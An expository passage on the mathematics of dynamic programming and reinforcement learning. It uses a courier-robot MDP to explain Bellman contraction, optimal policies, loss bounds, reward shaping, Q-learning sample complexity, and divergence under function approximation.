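On this chain, the weight's long-run growth factor per step must be less than 1/γ, which is about 1.11 when γ = 0.9. The rewards 2ⁿ grow too fast for any such weight. The false solutions cγ⁻ⁿ grow by exactly 1/γ per step, so every admissible weight excludes them. Bounded rewards simplify the proof but are not essential, while the conclusion does require some limit on growth. The bounded theory leaves out an important case given in the notes, the control of a linear system whose cost rises with the square of its deviation from a target.

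### A best action in every state

Suppose a problem has one state and actions 1, 2, 3 and so on, where action n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n. No action is best, since each gives a smaller reward than the next. If T uses the least upper bound in place of the maximum, then T V = 1 + γV, and T is still a contraction. At γ = 0.9, value iteration converges to V* = 10. But every reward is less than 1, so every policy is worth less than 10, and there is no optimal policy.

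The values still converge even though there is no maximum, but no policy is exactly optimal. Some are nearly optimal. For example, always taking action 1,000 gives a value of 9.99. Adding a limiting action with reward 1 would restore an optimal policy. More generally, a maximum exists if the available actions form a compact set (in ordinary space, one that is closed and bounded) and the rewards and expected next values vary continuously with the action.

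With a continuum of states, the expected next value is an integral, which is defined only for measurable functions. Light (2024) identifies two requirements in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*. T must turn measurable functions into measurable functions, and some measurable rule must pick a best action in each state.

Light retells an example from Blackwell's 1965 paper that violates the first requirement. States and actions are numbers from 0 to 1. The reward is 1 if the pair (s, a) lies in a certain set B, and 0 otherwise. Starting from V = 0, one round gives the value 1 to exactly those states for which some action puts the pair in B. This set of states is the projection of B onto the state axis. Some Borel sets, which are sets that can be built from simple rectangles in countably many steps, have projections that are not Borel. For such a B, the values after one round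 are not a Borel function, so the second round is undefined in a theory restricted to Borel functions.

*Nonexistence of measurable optimal selections* gives a one-day problem in which the second requirement fails. Every state has an optimal action, but no Borel measurable rule selects one. Both difficulties disappear if the model is suitably continuous, or if we allow the larger class of universally measurable functions. Neither arises when the set of states is finite or countable, so someone who solves the problem on a finite grid won't encounter them.

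### One operator for every step

A single T can describe every step only if the process is Markov in the chosen states. Suppose the courier robot's motor overheats, so that a fast step always breaks the robot if the previous step was also fast, and is safe otherwise. If the robot always drives fast, it completes one fast step safely, breaks on the next, spends a step under repair, and starts again. Half of its fast steps end in a breakdown, so tallying them would reproduce the original table, with its breakdown probability of 0.5.

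Value iteration on that table converges, and the resulting policy is to always drive fast. From a cool start, this policy is actually worth 14.02. Alternating between fast and slow never breaks the robot and is worth 15.26. The two-state model cannot express this policy because it has only one "working" state. With that state split into "working, cool" and "working, hot", value iteration on the three states finds the better policy.

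The model must also stay the same over time. Suppose a contract pays 1 on odd days and 0 on even days, with γ = 0.9. The update is V → 1 + 0.9V for an odd day and V → 0.9V for an even day. Each is a contraction, but they have different fixed points. Applying them in turn gives values that settle into a cycle between 5.26 and 4.74. These are the correct values for odd and even days respectively, and including whether the day is odd or even in the state restores a single operator with a single fixed point. This works only if the modeller knows the pattern of change in advance.

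### Discount factors that vary

Economists often let the discount factor depend on the state, for example because interest rates vary. In some states it may exceed one. Suppose it is 1.1 in state A and 0.8 in state B. One round of value iteration can then enlarge an error by 10%. But if the two states alternate, any two successive rounds multiply the error by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so value iteration still converges.

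When there is no choice of actions, the general condition uses a matrix of transition probabilities, each multiplied by the discount factor of the state it starts from. The spectral radius of this matrix is the factor by which its powers grow or shrink per step in the long run. Toda (2021), in *Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting*, requires a spectral radius of this kind, rather than the discount factor, to be below one. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) proves that under this condition, with finitely many states, applying the Bellman operator some number of times is a contraction.

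*Dynamic Programming with State-Action-Dependent Discounting* (Yeh, 2024) extends the theory to discount factors that also depend on the action, and shows that each individual round is a contraction in a suitable weighted sup norm. In the example, if A has 1.17 times the weight of B, each round shrinks the weighted error by a factor of about 0.94.

An average discount factor below one does not guarantee convergence. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (2019) shows that the convergence condition is more likely to fail when the discount factor is higher on average, more volatile or more persistent. Persistence alone can make it fail, as the two-state example below shows. In each row, the system spends half its time in each state in the long run, so the average discount factor is 0.95.

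| How the state changes | Spectral radius |
|---|---|
| A and B alternate | 0.94 |
| A coin toss picks the next state | 0.95 |
| The state stays the same with probability 0.9 | 1.02 |

In the last row, long spells in A increase the weight on distant rewards faster than long spells in B reduce it, so the total is infinite if the rewards are positive. The conclusion needs a condition on the long-run product of the discount factors, and only the simplest proof needs each factor to be below one.

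### Order in place of distance

A more recent approach proves convergence from monotonicity. Peng, Stachurski and Yang (2026), in *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity*, build on the framework of *Dynamic Programs on Partially Ordered Sets* (2023), in which value functions need only have an order, so that one can say when one is at least as large as another. They assume that each policy's operator T^π preserves this order, has a unique fixed point, and converges to it from every starting guess. They don't assume this of T itself, and they require no particular speed. If greedy policies also exist, the costs have a suitable lower bound, and decreasing sequences with a lower bound have limits, then Bellman's equation has a unique solution and an optimal policy exists. Value iteration converges from any guess that the first round does not raise in any state. (They minimise costs; for rewards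 the directions are reversed.)

One of their examples shows that value iteration can reach the exact value of every state even if the least upper bound of its errors never shrinks. The states are 0, 1, 2 and so on. In each state k ≥ 1, continuing to state k − 1 costs 2⁻ᵏ and stopping costs 1, while stopping at 0 is free. Continuing all the way to 0 costs 1 − 2⁻ᵏ in total, so it is always better than stopping early. If value iteration starts from zero, then after n rounds the values are exact in states 0 to n, but in states far above n they are still close to 0 when they should be close to 1. The least upper bound of the errors is therefore 1 after every round.

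Peng and colleagues prove that in this example no number of rounds is a contraction in the sup norm or any equivalent norm. Norms with unbounded weights are not equivalent to the sup norm, and one of them does give a contraction here. With weight 2ᵏ in state k, each round halves the error. The order-theoretic theorem doesn't require finding such weights, but it gives no rate of convergence and no rule for when to stop.

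The theorem applies to a classical problem of statistical testing. An inspector must decide which of two distributions produced a series of samples, and each further sample costs c. The state is the inspector's current belief. There is no discounting, and sampling has no deadline. If the two wrong decisions cost L₀ and L₁, the expected number of samples under any sensible policy is at most (L₀L₁/c²)²/Δ, where Δ measures how much the distributions differ. So value iteration converges if the distributions differ at all.

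Monotonicity by itself does not give convergence. The operator for the alternating states A and B is monotone at γ = 1, but its iterates oscillate even though there is only one policy. Contraction without monotonicity gives a unique fixed point, but that point may not be the best value in every state. Suppose that in state 2 one can take a reward of 0 or 1 and finish, and that the value of state 1 is −½ times the value of state 2. The operator that takes the best action in each state is a contraction with fixed point (−½, 1), but taking 0 in state 2 gives the values (0, 0), which is better in state 1. This example cannot occur in an MDP, because it puts a negative weight on the value of state 2 and transition probabilities are never negative.

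Peng and colleagues leave open how to extend their theorem to unbounded costs and how much of it still holds when some value functions have no greedy policy. *Dynamic Programming in Ordered Vector Space* (2025) uses a related approach to cover discount rates that vary over time. It requires the policy operators to contract in the long run, in a sense defined by order.

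## What does the theorem say about the policy, as opposed to the values?

The contraction theorem guarantees that value iteration approaches V*, but V* is a list of values, and the robot needs to choose an action. It can do so by acting greedily under V*. As the convergence proof showed, this achieves V* from every state, and no other policy that depends only on the current state achieves more. However, there may be several greedy policies, and acting greedily under a slightly wrong estimate of V* can reduce the expected return by far more than the error in the estimate.

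### A policy that needs no memory

Could a policy with memory do better than the greedy one? For example, it might drive fast until the second breakdown and then slowly for the next ten steps.

Let U(s) be the least upper bound on what any policy can earn from s, including policies that randomise or use the whole history. Every such policy takes some first action a, collects r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′. What it does from there is again a policy of the same broad kind, so it earns at most U(s′). No policy can therefore earn more than the best value of r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′), which is (T U)(s). Hence U ≤ T U, and by monotonicity

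U ≤ T U ≤ T²U ≤ …

This sequence converges to V*, so U ≤ V*. The greedy policy already achieves V*, so policies with memory can do no better. *Markov Decision Processes* (Szepesvári, 2023) gives the first half of this argument and allows policies with memory from the start. *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2025) gives a machine-checked proof that some optimal policy needs neither memory nor randomness.

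In lecture slides, Jamieson says this is surprising because a rule that looks only at the current state can do as well as any policy with a memory. This is possible partly because expected reward depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less. The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* state that for any policy and any start, some memoryless policy produces the same discounted frequencies.

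The memoryless policy that matches another policy's value can depend on the starting state. Suppose the courier remembers its first state, and always drives slowly if it started in "working" and always fast if it started in "broken". It earns 10 from "working" and 12.41 from "broken". No memoryless policy has both values, because under any such policy the value of "broken" is 0.9 times the value of "working". Always driving fast is at least as good from both starts, as the theorem requires.

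All of this assumes that the states are Markov. Memory did help the overheating robot, whose two states were not.

### When several policies are optimal

V* is unique, but more than one policy may be optimal, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out. Suppose fast driving earned the courier 1.45 instead of 2. Always driving fast would then be worth 1.45/0.145 = 10 from "working" and 9 from "broken", the same as always driving slowly. Both actions are greedy under V*, so every policy is optimal, including one that chooses between them at random at each step.

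Suppose fast driving endangers pedestrians and slow driving does not. The rewards don't account for this danger, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer slow. Starting from zero, value iteration picks fast in round 1 and slow in round 2, and from round 3 on the two actions tie exactly. A program that breaks ties by taking the first maximum in its list would then choose whichever speed is listed first.

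The robot's owner can break such a tie by any second criterion, such as safety, without losing any stated reward. A small change in the rewards can also remove the tie, so the optimal policy can switch abruptly even though the optimal value changes gradually. Slow driving is the only optimal action if fast driving earns 1.44, and fast driving is the only one if it earns 1.46. Over that range, V*(working) rises only from 10 to 10.07.

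*The Fundamental Theorem* calls ties "extremely common" and notes that copying an action under a second name is enough to create one. That kind of tie is harmless because both names stand for the same behaviour, but the courier's tie matters because the two policies would have the courier act differently in the street.

### Right actions from wrong values

In the original example, with a reward of 2 for fast driving, the greedy action was right in round 1, when the largest error in the values was 13.79. To see how this can happen, compare the two actions under an arbitrary guess V. Fast beats slow when

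2 + 0.45 [V(working) + V(broken)] > 1 + 0.9 V(working),

which simplifies to V(working) − V(broken) < 2.22. Only the difference between the two values matters. Under V* it is 1.38, and in the first few rounds it is 0, 2, 1.1 and 1.51. The values are all far too low, but they are too low by similar amounts, and this does not affect the choice.

Any estimate within 0.42 of V* in both states also leads to the right action, since errors that small change the difference by at most 0.84. The convergence bound guarantees this accuracy only after 34 rounds, although value iteration gave the right policy from the start.

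Farahmand observes in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* that practitioners often see nearly optimal behaviour from value estimates that are still far off. He explains this by the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. A large gap makes errors in the estimates less likely to change which action is chosen, and where the gap is small, a wrong choice loses little value at that step. He proves that the expected loss is at most proportional to the error in Q* raised to the power 1 + ζ, where ζ ≥ 0 is larger when small gaps are rarer. With ζ = 1, halving the error divides the bound by four.

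In a finite model, the greedy policy always becomes optimal after finitely many rounds, because the errors eventually become too small to lift a worse action above the best one. The smaller the smallest gap, the longer this can take, and nobody knows the gap in advance. The policy may also get worse on the way. With a fast reward of 1.46, the greedy action is the right one in round 1, the wrong one in round 2, and the right one again from round 3. (The mistake is cheap: driving slowly forever would lose only 0.07.)

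### How much a wrong estimate can cost

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, bound the damage without knowing any gaps. Suppose an estimate V̂ is within ε of V* in every state, and let π be a greedy policy under V̂. Then from every state,

V* − V^π ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

That is 18ε at γ = 0.9 and 198ε at γ = 0.99.

The notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* give a short proof that uses only contraction. Since V* = T V* and V^π = T^π V^π, and since T V̂ = T^π V̂ because π is greedy under V̂, we can write

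V* − V^π = (T V* − T V̂) + (T^π V̂ − T^π V*) + (T^π V* − T^π V^π).

By contraction, the first bracket is at most γε in size, and so is the second. The third is at most γ times the distance between V* and V^π. If L is that distance, then

L ≤ 2γε + γL,

and solving for L gives the bound.

Singh and Yee's proof, which considers the state with the largest loss, shows where the factor of 2 comes from. An estimate can undervalue the best action by γε and overvalue a bad one by γε, so the policy chooses the bad action even though it is worse by 2γε. If the policy makes such a mistake at every step, the losses add up to 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …).

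The numerator contains γ because the errors affect only the next state's value, which the operator discounts by one step. Singh and Yee note that this makes their bound tighter by a factor of γ than the one in Bertsekas's 1987 textbook. If Q* is estimated instead, the errors enter the comparison directly and the bound becomes 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε at γ = 0.9. Errors of up to α in the rewards add 2α/(1 − γ) to the bound for V*.

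No smaller bound holds for all models. In the chapter *Contractive Models*, Bertsekas gives a two-state example that can be pictured as a robot blocking a street. The robot can stay there and be fined 1.8 per step, or move for free to a parking space and remain there. Let γ = 0.9. Moving is optimal, and V* is zero in both states. Suppose the estimate is +1 for the street and −1 for the parking space, so that ε = 1. Staying in the street then appears to be worth −1.8 + 0.9 = −0.9, and moving 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. Because the two actions tie, a greedy policy may stay forever and lose 1.8/0.1 = 18.

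The bound is loose for the original courier. The greedy policy can choose slow only if the estimate is off by at least 0.42, and at an error of 0.42 the bound allows a loss of 7.6. Always driving slowly actually loses 3.79, about half as much.

At high discount factors, the bound is useful only if the estimate is very accurate. At γ = 0.9, an estimate within 1% of the courier's V*(working) guarantees a loss of at most 2.5 out of 13.79. At γ = 0.99, V*(working) is 133.8, and an estimate within 1% guarantees only a loss of at most 265. The courier's rewards are never negative, so no policy can lose more than 133.8 anyway.

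The bound also affects how long to run value iteration. The 69 rounds that bring the courier's values within 0.01 guarantee only that the policy loses at most 0.18. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 by this bound takes 97 rounds.

In practice ε is unknown, but it is at most the Bellman error divided by 1 − γ. *Upper bounds on policy loss* uses this to bound the loss by 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the Bellman error, or 180 times at γ = 0.9. *Contractive Models* proves a bound of 2/(1 − γ) times the Bellman error, or 20 times at the same γ. The first bound is larger here because its derivation divides by 1 − γ twice.

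### A small loss can be a complete failure

Singh and Yee qualify their result with a warning that a small loss in discounted reward "need not always correspond to the intuitive notion of 'near success'" in a task. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, the goal is twenty steps away, and γ = 0.5. Going straight there is worth 0.5²⁰, or about 0.00000095, and never going there is worth 0. From that starting point, a policy that never reaches the goal is therefore within one millionth of optimal.

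Tiny errors can produce such a policy. The state one step closer to the goal has twice the value of the starting state. If the estimate is too high by half a millionth at the start and too low by half a millionth one step closer, staying put looks better than moving, so the robot never leaves.

Value iteration has the same problem if it stops early. If it starts with all values at zero and stops once they change by less than 0.001, it stops after eleven rounds. At that point every state more than ten steps from the goal still has a value of zero, so all directions look equally good from twenty steps away.

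With γ = 0.99, reaching the same goal is worth 0.82, so the failure is easy to see in the values. Singh and Yee advise choosing the sizes of the rewards and the discount factor carefully, so that small numerical errors cannot make the policy fail at what matters. Increasing the reward for the goal to a million would raise the difference in value between success and failure to 0.95. This would help if the errors stayed the same size, but it wouldn't change which policies are optimal.

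### Rewards that lead to the same policies

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. (It also means that a loss of 0.18 says little until one knows what a reward of 1 stands for.) Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identify a second safe change, now known as potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

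γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run, the discounted additions cancel in pairs. The +γΦ(s′) from one step cancels the −γΦ(s′) from the next, and only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's value from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount.

For the courier, let Φ be 2 in "working" and 0 in "broken".

| Action | Original reward | Expected reward after shaping |
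|---|---|---|
| slow | 1 | 0.8 |
| fast | 2 | 0.9 |
| repair | 0 | 1.8 |

Repair now has the largest reward of any action, up from zero. Yet from "working", always driving slowly is worth 8 and always driving fast is worth 11.79, each exactly 2 less than before. So the reward for a single action may be a poor guide to how desirable the action is.

The notes *Reward Shaping* point out that if Φ is V*, the new optimal value function is zero everywhere. For the courier, the expected reward would then be 0 for fast and repair and −0.38 for slow. An agent that looked only at the next reward would act optimally, but setting up these rewards requires knowing V*.

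Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the optimal policies unchanged when a task never ends, since it is the same as shaping with a constant potential. It can change them when a task can end, because the final state must keep a reward of zero and, as Skalse and colleagues specify in their definition, a potential of zero. Suppose finishing a delivery earns 1 and ends the task, and γ = 0.9. With a bonus of 0.2 for every step before the end, putting off the delivery forever is worth 0.2/0.1 = 2, more than finishing at once is worth.

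Other well-meant bonuses fail in similar ways. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an agent that went in circles because its added reward did not come from a potential. If a robot earns a bonus for each step towards the goal and loses nothing for steps away from it, it can collect the bonus again on every lap. A potential prevents this because it subtracts the bonus when the robot moves away from the goal.

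Ng and colleagues also prove that these are the only transformations that are safe without further assumptions about the MDP. For one known MDP, many more changes are safe, and Skalse and colleagues characterise them exactly. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

expected value of R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. The function Ψ is the optimal value function for the new reward. In the courier's case, this allows the reward for fast driving to be any number above 1.45 if the other rewards stay the same. Someone who watched the robot always drive fast could not tell whether fast driving earned 1.5 or 100.

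The larger class of safe changes depends on the transition probabilities. If the breakdown probability is 0.5, fast driving is optimal whether it earns 1.5 or 2. If the probability is 0.8, fast driving is worth 8.72 when it earns 1.5 and 11.63 when it earns 2, and it is optimal only when it earns 2. Positive rescaling and potential-based shaping are safe at both probabilities. They also preserve the ranking of all policies. Skalse and colleagues think preserving the ranking may be prudent because many learning algorithms do not find the best policy.

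### The highest value on average

V* is an expectation, so a policy with a slightly higher average is better in the model however widely its outcomes vary. If one action gives a reward of 10 for certain and another gives 10,001 with a probability of one in a thousand and nothing otherwise, the gamble is optimal because it averages 10.001. Economists call this risk neutrality.

In the original courier example, attitudes to risk make no difference. Even if the robot broke down after every fast step, its return from "working" would be 2/0.19 = 10.53, more than the 10 it would get by driving slowly. Attitudes to risk do matter if the reward is 1.45 per fast step, because slow driving then returns exactly 10, while fast driving returns 10 on average but can return anything from 7.63 to 14.5, with a standard deviation of 0.87. If the reward is 1.5, fast driving is the only optimal policy because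 its average return is 10.34, although it can return as little as 7.89.

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) surveys alternatives to the plain expectation. One common choice, based on an exponential function, is roughly the mean minus θ/2 times the variance, where a positive θ means aversion to risk. With θ = 1 and a fast reward of 1.5, fast driving scores about 9.94, so slow driving is better by this measure.

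*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that adjusting the rewards cannot, in general, reproduce the effect of the standard risk-averse utility functions (exponential, isoelastic and quadratic). One reason to expect such a result is that some policy without memory always maximises expected discounted reward, but a risk-sensitive goal can require a policy with memory.

For example, suppose fast driving earns 1.45 and the owner wants to maximize the chance that the total is at least 11. If the robot always drives slowly, its total never reaches 11. After three fast steps without a breakdown, it can drive slowly from then on and be sure of a total of 11.22. It should therefore drive fast until driving slowly guarantees at least 11, and then drive slowly, so its action in "working" depends on what it has already earned. No memoryless policy has as good a chance. Adding the running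 total and the elapsed time to the state would remove the need for memory.

One response is to compute the whole distribution of the total reward instead of its average. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that the optimality operator for distributions is not a contraction in any metric. Ties are one source of instability. When fast driving earns 1.45, both speeds have the value 10, but one has a single outcome and the other has many. If the algorithm breaks the tie differently from round to round, the distribution keeps changing while its average stays at 10. *One-Step Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports this kind of instability in a distributional algorithm on a toy problem with infinitely many optimal policies.

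Knowing the distribution also does not by itself make more objectives solvable. Dynamic programming can optimise only certain properties of the total reward. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, identify exactly which ones and find that distributional methods add none. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) handles more objectives by adding a record of past rewards to the state. Its method can optimise the expected value of any function of the total reward when the number of steps is fixed and there is no discounting. With discounting and no final step, it is unknown whether the method can optimise any objective that is not an expected value of this kind.

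## Does the guarantee survive when values are learned or approximated?

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities to compute T V, and a table with one entry per state to store the result. A firm that has just bought the courier robot may not know how often fast driving breaks it, and a robot with a camera has far more possible states than any table can hold. An agent can still learn V* from experience without knowing the probabilities, but it needs many samples. If the values are approximated instead of stored in a table, they may diverge, even in a model with two states and no rewards.

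### Learning from samples

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it changes that one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ].

The step size η is between 0 and 1. The bracket, called the target, has the same form as the Bellman operator but uses the value of the state that came next instead of the average over all possible next states. Over many samples, the targets average out to the value the operator would give. Chen and colleagues therefore treat Q-learning as stochastic approximation, a method that Robbins and Monro published in 1951 for finding the fixed point of a map that one can only observe with noise.

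Suppose the courier's estimates are already correct. After a fast step that goes well, the target for Q(working, fast) is 2 + 0.9 × 13.79 = 14.41. After a breakdown, it is 2 + 0.9 × 12.41 = 13.17. The two targets average to the correct value, 13.79, but neither equals it, so with η = 1 the estimate would never settle.

Updating every entry at once replaces Q, on average, with (1 − η)Q + ηTQ, where η is the step size and T now acts on action values. This map is a contraction with factor 1 − η(1 − γ). A small step size averages out more of the noise but weakens the contraction. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the average update is guaranteed to remove only 1% of the error.

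In a finite model with bounded rewards, Q-learning converges to Q* with probability one under certain conditions. One is that the step sizes for each entry have an infinite sum while their squares have a finite sum. Steps of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on satisfy this, but steps of 1, ¼, 1/9 and so on shrink too fast, so early targets computed from poor estimates have a permanent influence. With constant steps, the noise never averages out.

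The other condition is that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Suppose the courier robot's estimates all start at zero, it drives slowly first, and it then always takes the action with the highest estimate. Q(working, slow) becomes positive and Q(working, fast) stays at zero, so the robot never drives fast. Its estimate for slow driving converges to 10, which is the correct value of the policy it follows, but it never finds the policy worth 13.79. A common remedy is to pick a random action with some small probability at each step.

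### How many samples?

Convergence in the limit says little about how long to wait. Chen and colleagues study the convenient case in which a simulator supplies one fresh sample for every state and action in each round. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Q-learning estimates every entry of Q* to within ε using about

SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the permitted error multiplies this number by four, as it does in most problems of estimating an average. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000. For comparison, the number of rounds of value iteration in the courier example rose by a factor of about 14.

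A rough argument explains most of the fourth power:

- The value of the next state can be anywhere from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), so a single target can be wrong by that much.
- An error that recurs in every round builds up by another factor of 1/(1 − γ), because each estimate feeds into the next.
- The number of samples needed to average out noise grows with the square of its size, which gives (1/(1 − γ)²)², a fourth power.
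- Each update removes only a fraction η(1 − γ) of the old error, which adds a fifth power.

Chen and colleagues first prove a bound with this fifth power, then reduce it to a fourth power by analyzing the variance more closely. The targets cannot be as noisy as the worst case at every step, because the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ).

A better analysis cannot remove the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ) from the Q-learning bound. Chen and colleagues present a model with four states and two actions in which Q-learning needs that many rounds, up to logarithmic factors, whether its steps are constant or shrink roughly like 1/t. Using the samples to estimate the transition probabilities and then solving the estimated model requires fewer samples. About SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) are enough, and no method can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

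One explanation for the gap is that Q-learning takes the maximum of noisy estimates. Suppose slow and fast driving are both worth 10, and each estimate is independently 9 or 11 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 11 three times out of four, so it averages 10.5. Q-learning then passes this overestimate on to other states. With only one action, there is no maximum to take, and the same procedure, known as temporal-difference learning, needs only the third power.

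### When the values do not fit in a table

When there are too many states for a table, one can approximate the values with a formula that has a few adjustable numbers. The obvious way to adapt value iteration is to apply T at the states and then choose the numbers that best fit the result. *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) shows that this can fail even in a very simple model.

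State 1 leads to state 2, which leads to itself. There are no choices, and every reward is zero, so the true values are zero. The formula gives state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w, where w is one adjustable number. Setting w = 0 gives the true values exactly.

Start from some other w. Both states lead to state 2, so T assigns both of them the value 2γw. The formula cannot represent two equal values other than zero, so one picks the new number w′ that minimises the squared error

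(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w′ = 6γw, so each round multiplies w by 6γ/5. If γ is greater than 5/6, w grows without limit. For example, if γ = 0.9 and w starts at 1, w exceeds 2,000 after 100 rounds.

T is still a contraction here, so the fitting step must be what undoes it. The first round at γ = 0.9 looks like this:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Largest value | Euclidean length |
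|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.24 |
| After applying T | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.55 |
| After fitting | 1.08 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.41 |

The Bellman operator T shrinks the distance between two value functions in the sup norm, but it can increase their Euclidean distance. Least-squares fitting with a linear model never increases the Euclidean distance, but it can increase the sup-norm distance. Applying T and then fitting the result therefore need not shrink the distance in either norm, so the contraction guarantee can fail when values are approximated this way.

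Fitting in the sup norm can also diverge. The w′ that minimises the larger of the two errors is 4γw/3, so the iteration diverges when γ exceeds 3/4. Whichever norm is used for fitting, the best fits to two nearby targets can be farther apart than the targets themselves.

Changing how much each state counts in the fit can make the method converge. If state 1 has a share p of the total weight, each round multiplies w by γ(4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p). At γ = 0.9, the method diverges when p is more than one third and converges when it is less. In the long run the system spends all its time in state 2, so weighting the states by how often they occur would set p = 0 and restore the factor γ. For a fixed policy, this weighting works for any formula that is linear in its adjustable numbers. But when the agent is also choosing its policy, the frequencies depend on the policy, the policy depends on the values,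 and the values depend on the fit.

The example has only one policy, but algorithms can also diverge when there are several to choose from. In *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*, Fairbank and Alonso construct cases in which several major algorithms diverge while following a greedy policy.

Neural networks are far more flexible than w and 2w, but flexibility alone does not prove that they converge. Rawat notes that reinforcement learning algorithms have no guarantee of global convergence outside the tabular case and can settle on a poor policy without warning. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) lists the assumption that tabular convergence carries over to neural networks as a practical pitfall. One common stabiliser is a target network, a copy of the network that is frozen for a while so that the targets it supplies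 don't move during the fit. This would not be enough in the two-state example, because each complete fit of w to frozen targets multiplies w by 6γ/5.

### Approximations that keep the contraction

The contraction survives if the fitted value of every state is a weighted average of the targets, with fixed weights. As in the averaging step of the convergence proof, such a fit never enlarges the sup norm, so T followed by the fit is still a contraction with factor γ. The simplest method of this kind is state aggregation, which sorts the states into groups and gives each group a single value. Interpolating between a few reference states also qualifies.

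The iteration then converges, but not necessarily to the best available approximation. If the courier's two states are grouped and share a single value v, applying T to (v, v) gives 2 + 0.9v for "working" and 0.9v for "broken". With equal weights, their average is 1 + 0.9v, so v converges to 10. The best single approximation to the optimal values, 13.79 and 12.41, is 13.10, with a maximum error of 0.69. At v = 10 the maximum error is 3.79. The greedy policy is still to drive fast, because that choice depends only on the difference between the two values, which is zero here and therefore below the threshold of 2.22.

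Tsitsiklis and Van Roy bound the damage in terms of e, the largest difference in V* within any group. The error in the values is at most e/(1 − γ), and the loss from acting greedily is at most

2γe/(1 − γ)².

For the courier, e is 1.38, so these bounds are 13.79 and 248. The first is more than three times the true error, and the second is useless here because the policy loses nothing.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy used aggregation to produce a strategy for Tetris, where a state consists of the falling piece and a wall of 200 squares, each full or empty. They described the wall by its height and its number of holes, which reduces the table to 21 × 201 = 4,221 entries. With their discount factor of 0.9999, the bound on the loss is about 200 million times e. They call this wide margin "distressing", but expect that real problems will rarely come close to it.

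Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, proves that with equal weights no smaller bound holds for all models. Weighting states by their long-run frequency is better. The fast-driving courier spends two thirds of its time working, and with those weights v = 4/3 + 0.9v, so v = 13.33 and the largest error falls from 3.79 to 0.92. If the weights match the frequencies under the resulting greedy policy, Van Roy removes a factor of 2/(1 − γ) from the bound, provided the loss is averaged over states by how often the policy visits them. He warns that such a solution may not exist, and that no known algorithm is guaranteed to find one for a broad class of problems.

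### An error in every round

A simpler bound covers any kind of approximation, as long as someone can limit the error it makes each time. Suppose Vₖ₊₁ differs from T Vₖ by at most ε in every state, in every round. Then

‖Vₖ₊₁ − V*‖ ≤ γ‖Vₖ − V*‖ + ε.

Each update multiplies the existing error by at most γ and adds a new error of at most ε, so in the long run the total error is at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). By Singh and Yee's bound, a greedy policy based on these values then loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ)² compared with an optimal policy. At γ = 0.9, the values end up within 10ε of V* and the policy loses at most 180ε. At γ = 0.99, the bounds are 100ε and 19,800ε.

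This is consistent with the divergence in the two-state example, where the fit differs from T V by 0.72w at γ = 0.9. That error grows with w, so no fixed ε covers every round. Using the bound requires knowing that the approximation stays accurate for every function the iteration will produce, including the inaccurate intermediate ones, so being able to represent V* exactly is not enough.

### A softer maximum

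An agent that explores does not always take the action with the highest estimated value. One way to build this into the operator is the Boltzmann softmax, which replaces the maximum over actions with a weighted average of their estimated values. An action with estimated value q gets a weight proportional to exp(q/τ). As τ, called the temperature, approaches zero, the average approaches the maximum.

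Unlike the maximum, this average can fall when one of the values rises. With τ = 1, the values 5 and 0 average to 4.97, but raising the 0 to 2 lowers the average to 4.86 because the worse action gets more weight. The average can also change by more than any of its terms. It is 1.73 for the values 2 and 1 and 2.86 for the values 3 and 0, so it changes by 1.13 when each value changes by 1. After discounting by 0.9, the change is still 1.01, so one round can move two guesses further apart.

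At higher discount factors, the operator can have several fixed points. Suppose the courier has a contract that pays 0.1 for each step it continues, or it can quit and receive nothing more. With γ = 0.99, continuing forever is worth 10. At τ = 1, the softmax operator is

V → x / (1 + exp(−x)), where x = 0.1 + 0.99V.

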